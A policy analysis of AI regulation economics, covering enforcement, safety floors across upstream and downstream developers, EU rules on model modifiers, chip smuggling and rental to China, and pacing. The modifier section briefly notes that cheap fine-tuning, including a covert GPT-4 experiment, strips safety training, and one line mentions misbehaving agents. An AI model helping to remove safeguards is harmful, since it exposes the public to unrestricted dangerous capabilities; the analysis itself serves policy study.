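| Whom the rule must restrain | Identifiable? | Something to lose? | Visible act? | Who responds? | Result so far |
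|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data protection authority | Responded within a month |
| Sellers of nudification apps | To the store | Access to customers | Yes | App stores | Apps gone from search results |
| Owners of nudification websites | Some | Often little | Yes, except consent | City attorney | 11 sites closed, many others open |
| New York employers | Yes | Yes | Rarely | City department, mostly after complaints | 18 of 391 posted audits |
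| Hackers with Claude accounts | Sometimes | Often little | To Anthropic | Anthropic | Bans, with unknown misses |
| Criminals with private models | Rarely | Often little | Only the harm | Police | No monitoring |

Each condition matters because the expected penalty is roughly the chance that someone notices the act, times the chance that officials can identify the offender, times the chance that they respond, times what the offender can lose. If any one of these is close to zero, the others can't make up for it. New York's employers are easy to find and have plenty of money, but hardly anyone can observe how much weight they give a score.

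Utah's pilot for new AI prescriptions seems to meet all four conditions, since physicians and the state watch a named company that would lose its permission to operate if it broke the terms. The design is promising, but the pilot is only about two months old and hasn't yet been shown to work.

When the user doesn't meet these conditions, a gatekeeper that does can sometimes help, as the app stores did. But some nudification websites already accept cryptocurrency, and someone who runs a model at home may not need a gatekeeper.

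Open-weight models weaken rules on use much more against criminals than against ordinary firms. A bank or hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers escapes the developer's monitoring, but it still has an address, assets and a regulator. Officials can inspect its decisions about loans or patients whichever model it uses.

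## What happens when rules bind only one layer of the supply chain?

A hospital that has to meet a safety standard for its AI chatbot depends partly on the companies that built it. An upstream developer trains the general-purpose model to refuse dangerous requests, and a downstream developer adapts it to patients' questions. If the law holds only the downstream developer to a standard, the upstream developer may do less safety work and leave the downstream developer to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the finished product can then be less safe than it would have been with no rule.

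### Two developers and a safety floor

The analysis treats regulation as a game in which each player chooses what best serves its own goals, given how the others will respond. The government moves first and announces safety floors, or minimum levels of safety, for the upstream developer, the downstream developer or both. The developers then agree how to divide the product's revenue. The upstream developer builds a model and chooses its level of safety, which the downstream developer can raise before selling the product. If either developer withdraws, neither earns anything.

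In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. If the upstream developer supplies u units of safety and the finished product has s units, the payoffs are

upstream: δ × r × s − c₁ × u²

downstream: (1 − δ) × r × s − c₂ × (s − u)²

Here δ is the upstream developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₁ and c₂ are the developers' cost coefficients. Because the costs are squared, each further unit of work costs more than the last. Suppose the developers split the revenue equally (δ = 1/2), with r = 2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. The payoffs are then s − u² and s − (s − u)².

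Without any rules, the downstream developer adds 0.5 to whatever it receives. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 would earn it another 0.1 but cost it 0.11. The upstream developer faces the same trade-off and also supplies 0.5. The product reaches 1.0, and each developer is left with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now the government sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the finished product and enforces it only against the downstream developer. The product is already safer than that, but the floor changes what happens if the upstream developer supplies nothing, because the downstream developer must then supply the whole 0.9. The upstream developer collects half the revenue and does no work, so it earns 0.9 instead of 0.75. The downstream developer earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still more than it would earn by walking away. Without the floor, the upstream developer would have lost money by supplying nothing, because the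 downstream developer would have stopped at 0.5.

| Upstream floor | Downstream floor | Upstream supplies | Finished safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
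| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A downstream floor of 1.2 raises safety, but the upstream developer takes all the gains. It supplies about 0.10, the least that keeps its downstream partner from withdrawing.

With these numbers, a downstream floor below 0.75 changes nothing, while one between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that the simple game always has some weak downstream floor that lowers safety if both developers get part of the revenue. The harmful range is narrower when the upstream developer's share is small. If that share is 20 per cent, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 lower safety.

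Adding an upstream floor of 0.5 to the downstream floor of 0.9 restores safety to 1.0. Even an upstream floor of about 0.39 would be enough, because an upstream developer required to reach that level earns more by continuing to 0.5. An upstream floor alone never lowers safety in this example, since the downstream developer still adds its 0.5. A government that can regulate only one layer, and expects to pass only a modest standard, would therefore do better to regulate the upstream layer.

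Higher minimum standards on both layers can leave both developers better off. Each developer normally stops early because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue. Both would gain if both did more, but the downstream developer moves last and would save money by breaking a promise to do so. Binding both developers solves this, much as limits on supply and demand reinforce each other in a climate treaty. However, the payoffs count harm only to paying customers, so they don't show how high the standards should be.

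### When developers also compete on performance

In a second version of the game, the developers choose how much to invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved it by computer for 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares. In the basic case, each unit of performance or safety earned 1, and safety reached 0.5 without rules. Downstream floors just below 0.5 again lowered safety. The developers' combined payoff was highest with an upstream floor of 0.5 and a downstream floor of 1.0, and some pairs of floors gave them payoffs that no single floor could.

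The results also depend on whether working on safety makes performance more expensive to improve. If the law binds only the downstream developer, the upstream developer invests in performance and leaves safety to the downstream one. If the law binds only the upstream developer and combining safety and performance work is very expensive, the upstream developer takes on safety and the downstream one takes on performance. But if each kind of work makes the other cheaper, the upstream developer does more than the minimum the law requires.

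In one example, three downstream developers use the same model in different fields. A downstream safety floor of 1.2 lowers safety in two of the fields and in total across all three. Adding an upstream floor of 0.8 prevents these declines and makes the least safe product safer than it would be without rules. This matters for general-purpose models because the same standard can be strict for one product and weak for another.

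### Which assumptions matter most?

Officials can avoid a weak floor only if they can measure safety and know how safe the developers would make the product without a rule. Suppose they set a downstream floor of 1.05 in the simple game, but their test scores every product 0.1 too high. A product with a true safety of 0.95 will pass, so the effective floor is 0.95 and it backfires.

Safety also involves different kinds of hazards. An upstream developer can keep instructions for making nerve agents out of the training data, and a downstream developer can check a chatbot's advice on medicine doses for children, but neither can easily do the other's job. For hazards like these, the upstream developer has no work to pass downstream, and a rule that binds only one layer leaves some of them uncovered.

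The game assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. If the upstream developer expects compliance and supplies nothing, but its partner ignores the 0.9 floor, the product reaches only 0.5. The partner earns 0.25 by cheating and 0.09 by complying, so the expected fine would have to exceed 0.16 to deter cheating. A poorly enforced rule could do more damage than a well-enforced one if upstream developers expected it to be enforced.

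The EU is binding the upstream layer first. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though it has few frontier developers to watch. The duties for high-risk uses come later. The game favours this order, but the upstream duties don't set a minimum level of safety.

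The assumption about how the developers share revenue is more doubtful. The example above fixes the split at one half, but real companies could renegotiate once they knew the rule. Laufer and colleagues report that the floor in their own example backfires under several standard theories of bargaining, but that floor is only 2 per cent below the unregulated level. With the floor of 0.9 used here, the result depends on the theory. If the developers choose the split that maximises their combined payoff, the upstream developer gets about 89 per cent of the revenue and supplies 0.45, and safety still falls to 0.9. If they choose the split that maximises the product of their payoffs (Nash bargaining, a common standard), the upstream developer gets just under 20 per cent and keeps contributing, and safety stays at 1.0.

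Safety floors don't backfire in the game in Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One upstream developer does its own safety work, then negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms. The more of the work it leaves to these customers, the less it can charge them. The customers aim for a fixed total level of safety and add whatever is missing from what they receive. A floor below that total changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ because the game by Laufer and colleagues has simpler costs and doesn't directly model competition or bargaining.

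Tsoy's game still gives a reason to regulate upstream. The upstream developer's safety work makes every customer's product safer, but the developer doesn't earn the full value of that benefit in fees, so it may do too little of this work. A moderate minimum safety standard for the upstream developer can then raise the whole industry's profits. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

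Actual contracts don't fit either game exactly. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, describe upstream developers that charge one fee for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and another for using the result. The fine-tuning fee usually depends on the amount of data. A developer with this kind of contract could earn more when its customers have more safety training to do, which would restore its incentive to leave safety work to them. Neither game has been tested on the contracts or safety spending of real developers, so backfiring is plausible, but nobody knows how large the danger is. An upstream floor is a precaution that takes little extra work where officials already supervise the upstream developer.

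Both games also leave out open-weight releases. A developer that gives its model away may get no share of its users' revenue. In that case it has no paid safety work to withdraw, so a downstream floor can't backfire in the way described here. But Laufer and colleagues assume that the downstream developer can only add safety, and anyone with a model's weights can also remove it.

### When modifiers undo the upstream work

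Rules that bind only upstream developers leave a different gap because they don't cover the people and companies that modify someone else's model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) ask what governments should do about these downstream developers. There are many of them. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets them modify models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

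Some modifications remove or weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers have cheaply undone a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In one experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own servers until it acted on harmful instructions. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident.

Other modifications make a model more capable, for example by giving it tools. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others, which found that most such modifications improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

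Williams and colleagues admit they found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification caused harm. They suggest this may be because the link is hard to prove. News reports, for example, rarely establish whether a fake image came from a modified model.

Governments could regulate the modifiers directly, require upstream developers to guard against modification, or pass no new rules and rely on ordinary liability and voluntary guidance. These options work very differently depending on the modifier. One modifier might be a medical software company that fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers and accidentally weakens its safeguards. Another might be an anonymous programmer who downloads an open-weight model, deliberately removes its refusals and posts the result for anyone to use.

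Direct regulation would specify what the medical company must check and let officials step in if it didn't. But the company may not know enough about the original model to find what it has broken, and the cost of compliance would burden small firms most. The programmer would probably ignore the rule.

Upstream duties would suit the medical company better, though none would stop the programmer. The model's developer could screen the customers who fine-tune it, watch for warning signs and leave a margin for modification in its own safety assessment. But it might go too far, by forbidding all modification or storing customers' conversations for long periods. And if the law restricted only what upstream developers could train on, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

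Guidance is quick to issue, and the medical company would have good reason to follow it, partly because a court might treat it as the standard of reasonable care. Victims would still have to show which company's work caused the harm, and the programmer would be as hard to sue as any anonymous hacker.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance regardless and account for modification in any duties they impose on upstream developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if harm from modified models continued despite these measures. This order makes sense for companies like the medical one, whose modifications pass through the upstream developer's servers. For open-weight models, it relies almost entirely on what the developer does before release.

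### The EU's one-third test

The EU has already decided which modifiers to treat as model developers. The AI Act doesn't specify what kind of modification creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The Commission approved their content in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025).

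Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one indication of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The modifier then has to document only the changes and any new training data.

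For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, a third is 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A cluster of 100,000 H200 chips would need about ten days to do that much computation, but only seven hours for fine-tuning that used 1 per cent of the original compute. The test therefore exempts almost every modifier, as the Commission intended, so that most companies can build on existing models without the paperwork. But it also exempts the fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which takes little compute.

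If modifiers can't find out how much compute the original model took, the test uses a third of the EU's general threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For the model that took 10^26 operations, a modifier that doesn't know the figure therefore faces a limit ten times lower than one that does.

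The limit applies only when someone other than the original developer changes the model. However much a developer changes its own model, the result still counts as the same model and the developer's existing duties continue, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a draft under which changes using more than about 3 × 10^21 operations would have made it a new model.

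The Commission could still act against a modifier below the limit. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the one-third figure a rule of thumb and says the core test is whether the change is significant. Removing a frontier model's refusals arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal, regardless of the compute used. But the Commission seems unlikely to treat such a modifier as a provider, since its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

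Rules on use will fill part of the gap. If the medical company's product counts as high-risk, the company will have to manage its risks no matter how little compute the fine-tuning took. But the programmer who posts a stripped model isn't selling a medical product or any other high-risk system, and may have no duties under either set of rules.

Williams and colleagues sketch a test that depends less on compute. It would cover someone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe the result could be unacceptably dangerous. Those reasons could include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability, or heavy use of compute. Anyone covered would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough.

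This test would clearly cover the programmer. It would cover the medical company only if the company had some reason to suspect a problem, which could tempt companies not to look for one. Requiring companies to run a short set of safety tests after any fine-tuning of a frontier model would reduce that temptation, but it would also place some burden on honest firms.

But officials would still have to find the programmer, and others would already have copied the stripped model. So before releasing a model's weights, the upstream developer should also test versions it has stripped of safeguards and fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, since somebody else will probably make such versions within days of release.

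## Does restricted activity move abroad or to another time?

If a rule makes upstream developers test their models or slow their research, competitors in countries without such rules may do more, and this leakage would undo part of the rule's effect. Companies can also evade a rule, for example by smuggling chips, or do the restricted work before the rule begins. Most of the evidence comes from American attempts to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

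### Moving data centres

A strict American limit on training might lead developers to train elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data-centre finances and found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Losing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60 per cent as much as the delay. Computing equipment accounts for most of the investment and costs about the same everywhere, so cheaper land and labour abroad would save little.

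A production control that delayed projects for a year would give companies a strong reason to leave, while a modest tax would not. California's and New York's rules mostly require reports and plans, so they give developers little reason to move. A stricter rule could still apply to American companies abroad, since US chip controls already depend on where a buyer's parent company is based.

Chinese companies have already moved some of their AI training abroad. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that their training at foreign data centres rose steadily after April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The companies moved training to get better chips than they could buy at home rather than to escape a safety rule, but this shows that companies can move training abroad within months.

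### How many chips do smugglers bring into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that passed servers on to China, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.

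The other large case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia located about 86,000 of them in its data centres, and the missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in late November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. No charges were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

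Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. Suppose half of the alleged 282,000 reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, which is close to Epoch AI's central guess. The total would be 141,000/0.25, or 564,000. It would be 1.4 million if they had found only 10 per cent, and about 176,000 if they had found 80 per cent. Epoch AI's fuller calculation from the same evidence gives 530,000, with almost the same range. A second method, which multiplies the number of sellers in China by their sales, gives 700,000.

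Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three likely routes into China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

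Smuggling also seems to be growing. Epoch AI's central estimates of the amount smuggled are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in an earlier study (2025) that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent (range 1 to 40 per cent) of the training compute China acquired in 2024.

Estimating how much of the chip controls' effect smuggling has undone requires guessing what China would have bought without the controls. Suppose Chinese companies would have held 20 per cent of the world's compute, or about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. They had about 1.2 million from legal imports and Chinese factories. In that case, the controls withheld about 3.2 million, and smugglers restored about a fifth of that, or half at the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute.

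Even a fifth is enough for frontier training, since one company would need only about 100,000 of these chips in one place to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. RAND expects a chip shortage to hurt China more when it tries to deploy AI widely and test many approaches. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting the scale of AI use in China than at preventing the development of any particular model.

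### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent most of the computing power they were not allowed to import. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s. According to Carnegie, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie also counted at least 11 state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

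Nobody has a reliable total for how much computing power is used through remote access. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not say how much was involved when it announced its rule on the practice. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting 3 per cent of American compute through the cloud could already add more than 60 per cent to China's compute, because China is on course to own less than 5 per cent as much as the United States in 2026.

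The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre known to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, which works out to about 760 H200 chips. That many chips would need over a year to reach 10^25 operations. The rule therefore targets large training runs and large services, and does not restrict smaller customers.

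Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. Many of the contracts run for five to seven years, so dropping these customers would also be costly. It will take some months to find out whether operators drop their Chinese customers, obtain licences or carry on unlicensed.

Washington has meanwhile opened a legal route for chips to reach China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule on H200 sales could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Actual sales could be much lower, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips before. It restricted H20 imports after Washington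 allowed H20 exports again in July 2025.

### Will Chinese factories fill the gap?

People evade the controls by smuggling and renting chips. Leakage, as economists use the term, would occur if Chinese factories made more chips because American ones were scarce. So far they have not made many. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Huawei would produce only 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and 2 per cent in 2027 even if it made four million chips that year.

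Rhodium Group compared two policies over a longer period. Under the looser one, Chinese companies could rent chips through the big American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the US government would block smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraw permission for H200 sales. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
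|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, has argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's own chip industry. If Huang is right, the fair comparison for 2030 is between loose controls with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking and strict controls with fast growth. The ratio is 5 in both cases, though strict controls would still have nearly doubled it in 2027. If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls raise the ratio in every column.

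Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that current U.S. controls let important technology reach China while weakening American companies' incentive to invest.

### Distillation, theft and open-weight release

A follower with few chips can save work by copying the leader. It can train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation), or steal the leader's weights or training methods. The scale of distillation and theft is much harder to estimate than the number of smuggled chips, because copying leaves the original in place.

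Anthropic considers distillation a serious threat. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps its advantage partly by disrupting Chinese companies' "distillation attacks"; in the other, it loses that advantage partly by leaving gaps in its chip controls. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. A developer can count the suspicious requests it receives, but that number would not measure how much a rival's model improved by training on the answers.

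Theft could transfer much more at once. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) warns that China could close much or all of the US lead overnight by stealing weights or secret methods, or by distilling American models. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report for the view that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. This is evidence that theft is possible, but it gives little indication of how often it has happened.

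Chinese open-weight models are already widely used outside China. *China AI System #4*, a newsletter analysis, estimates that Chinese open models processed about 20 per cent of all tokens over six months, while mainland China accounted for 5 or 6 per cent of use. Even if everyone in mainland China used only those models, people elsewhere would have used them more than twice as much. An American rule that made domestic models weaker or more expensive would therefore leave many customers with a foreign alternative they already know.

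Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to release their models' weights. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, reports that export restrictions and scarce funding led these developers to concentrate on efficiency and on winning users. Many released their weights to gain market share, and they hope to earn money from cloud and support services.

### If American developers slow down, do their followers slow down too?

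In August, Lifland and colleagues argued that pacing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse models and methods to steal. *America First*, an essay on pacing, reaches a similar conclusion about open-weight models from other countries. It relies on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what explains those models' progress, and includes the caveat that Leech's confidence in the estimate is unclear.

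If they are right, leakage through copying is negative, because foreign developers do less when American ones slow down. But negative leakage does not guarantee that the United States stays ahead. Suppose the American leader and a Chinese follower each gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and the follower is 5 points, or six months, behind. A pacing rule halves the leader's gain to 5 points a year. The part of the follower's progress that comes from copying also halves, while the rest continues as before.

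| Share of follower's progress from copying | Follower's new speed (points a year) | Leakage | Time until the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1 year |
| 40% | 8 | −40% | 20 months |
| 80% | 6 | −80% | 5 years |
| All | 5 | −100% | Never |

If the copying share is 40 per cent, pacing slows both countries, as Lifland and colleagues argue, but China still takes the lead within two years, as their critics argue. To keep the lead for good, the United States would have to slow China by some other means as well, or resume its old speed before China caught up. Better security against theft and distillation would slow China at once, but it would also make China's progress depend less on the speed of the United States.

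How many chips a pacing rule frees for foreign rivals also depends on what the rule limits. A rule that made American companies buy fewer chips would leave more for everyone else. A cap on the share of compute used for research would mostly shift chips to serving customers, so it should free few of them.

People disagree about how bad it would be for the United States to lose its lead in AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. According to Rhodium Group, this view implies that the United States can safely pace its own development only if it slows China's at the same time.

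Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts his claim more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would have to cover, how large it would have to be, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. These are fair questions about a lead of a few months, but they have less force if AI systems soon start improving each other very rapidly, because such a lead could then become a very large difference in ability.

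### Can the United States afford to pace?

Parrack argues that it can, because its main advantage is in compute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much compute. Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* at ten to one.

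A nine-to-one national lead in compute gives American labs a smaller lead in research speed. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs are equally able. Speed rises more slowly than compute because researchers cannot simply divide a project into more parts to finish it sooner. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 per cent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 per cent left for safety, security and customers.

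Dean and Larsen propose a stricter cap, which would leave the company in their example with 23 per cent of its former research compute. If the Chinese lab devotes the same share of its compute to research as the American lab did before the cap, and does not slow down, the American lab would have 0.8 times its rival's research compute and progress about a tenth more slowly. Parrack's numbers therefore support a moderate cap better than a strict one, at least until American companies have bought more chips.

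Parrack's second argument is that if the two countries' finished models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for each Chinese attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and one American lab spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for other work. That figure, (9 − 0.5)/0.5, counts research at only one American lab. If three labs each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15.

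Pacing might also delay labs less than it seems to. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks and would give labs time to protect their models from spies.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, which would greatly affect research speed. If three Chinese labs of equal size merged their chips, the American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2, although the national ratio would stay the same. The United States could respond by letting its own companies pool resources, but competition law and the companies' rivalry would make this harder.

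Export controls might also fail while the United States slows down. Rhodium Group's looser scenario suggests the ratio could then fall to between three and five by 2030. Parrack's argument would still hold for a while at a ratio of five, but the United States would have much less room to slow research.

The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Capability measurements are imprecise, and outsiders can't see China's unreleased models, so officials might notice too late. They could reduce this risk by basing the pace on the measured gap and leaving a wide margin.

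A deal with China would make these calculations less important. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would refrain from holding back China's AI development if China agreed to pacing.

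This works only if the threatened restrictions would do serious harm, so it depends on stopping smuggling and unlicensed renting. Rhodium Group's figures imply that strict enforcement could double the compute ratio in 2027, from six to twelve. That would be a considerable threat, but it would be much weaker by 2030 if Chinese chipmaking had grown fast. Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it would lift the restrictions after a deal, and Beijing might doubt this because the rules have changed so often. Promising to share more compute is risky for the United States, since nobody can take back chips already in China if the deal collapses.

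### When use rules cross borders

A strict rule on use can make a company withdraw from a market, and its customers may then turn to a foreign service. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, many people looked for ways to keep using it. San Francisco's lawsuit left some nudification sites unavailable in California but not necessarily elsewhere. Such rules can protect people from the use of a product near them, but a site that blocks users in California can still produce pictures of Californians for customers in other states.

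A strict rule can also spread abroad, because foreign companies sometimes adopt it everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. Whether it happens depends mostly on what a separate version would cost. Suppose a company earns 100 in the EU and 400 elsewhere, complying costs 5 per cent of revenue, and maintaining two versions costs 30. Complying outside the EU as well would cost 20, which is less than maintaining two versions, so the company complies everywhere. If complying costs 10 per cent of revenue, extending it outside the EU would cost 40, so the company makes a separate EU version. If complying in the EU would cost more than the 100 it earns there, the company leaves the EU market.

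Duties that apply during training are likely to spread furthest abroad. When the EU requires a developer to assess a model's dangers, the assessment also covers the same model sold elsewhere, and training a second model would be very expensive. Most rules on use are easier to confine to one market. For example, a company can turn off workplace emotion recognition in the EU and keep selling it in the United States.

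Limits on what developers may build give foreign rivals an opportunity, which is the usual worry about production controls. But a duty to test or document a model can improve safety even in countries that never adopted it, as long as the developer wants to keep selling where the duty applies. The size of this benefit is uncertain because companies rarely reveal what they would have done without the rule.

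### The green paradox

A rule can also move an activity to an earlier date. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policies expected to tighten in future could raise emissions now, because owners of fossil fuels would hurry to sell them, an effect known as the green paradox. Peter Sinclair had used similar reasoning in 1992 to argue that carbon taxes should fall over time in present value, that is, after adjusting for interest.

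Suppose an owner can earn $40 on a barrel of oil today or $42 next year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The two are worth the same, since $42/1.05 = $40, so the owner has no reason to prefer either. If the government announces a tax on fuel use that will cut next year's profit to $37, selling next year is worth only about $35 today, so the owner sells now.

Hagem and Storrøsten (2019) show in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* that an announced cut in supply has the opposite effect on foreign owners. If a coalition of countries promises to extract less next year, buyers will bid more for the remaining fuel. A foreign owner who expects $47 a barrel next year, worth almost $45 today, will leave the barrel in the ground for now. The announcement delays foreign emissions if owners believe it.

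Earlier comparisons of taxes on supply and demand mostly covered a single period. Hagem and Storrøsten also count leakage between periods, and find that the best split between taxing consumers and taxing producers generally changes over time. If the present value of the harm from carbon falls, the consumers' share of the tax should fall too. They assume that the coalition controls its own production and consumption perfectly.

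The result on supply cuts depends on fuel being exhaustible, so it does not apply to chips. An oil company that sells less today has more to sell later, but a chipmaker that leaves its factory idle for a year has lost that year's production. A stored chip also loses value as faster ones appear. If the United States announces that it will sell fewer chips next year, a foreign chipmaker has a strong reason to sell all it can now and build another factory, and buyers have a reason to stock up.

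Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI. These chips kept working after the restriction began. The total includes ordinary purchases, so it is only an upper limit on stockpiling ahead of the restriction. Some demand then moved to illegal channels, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July.

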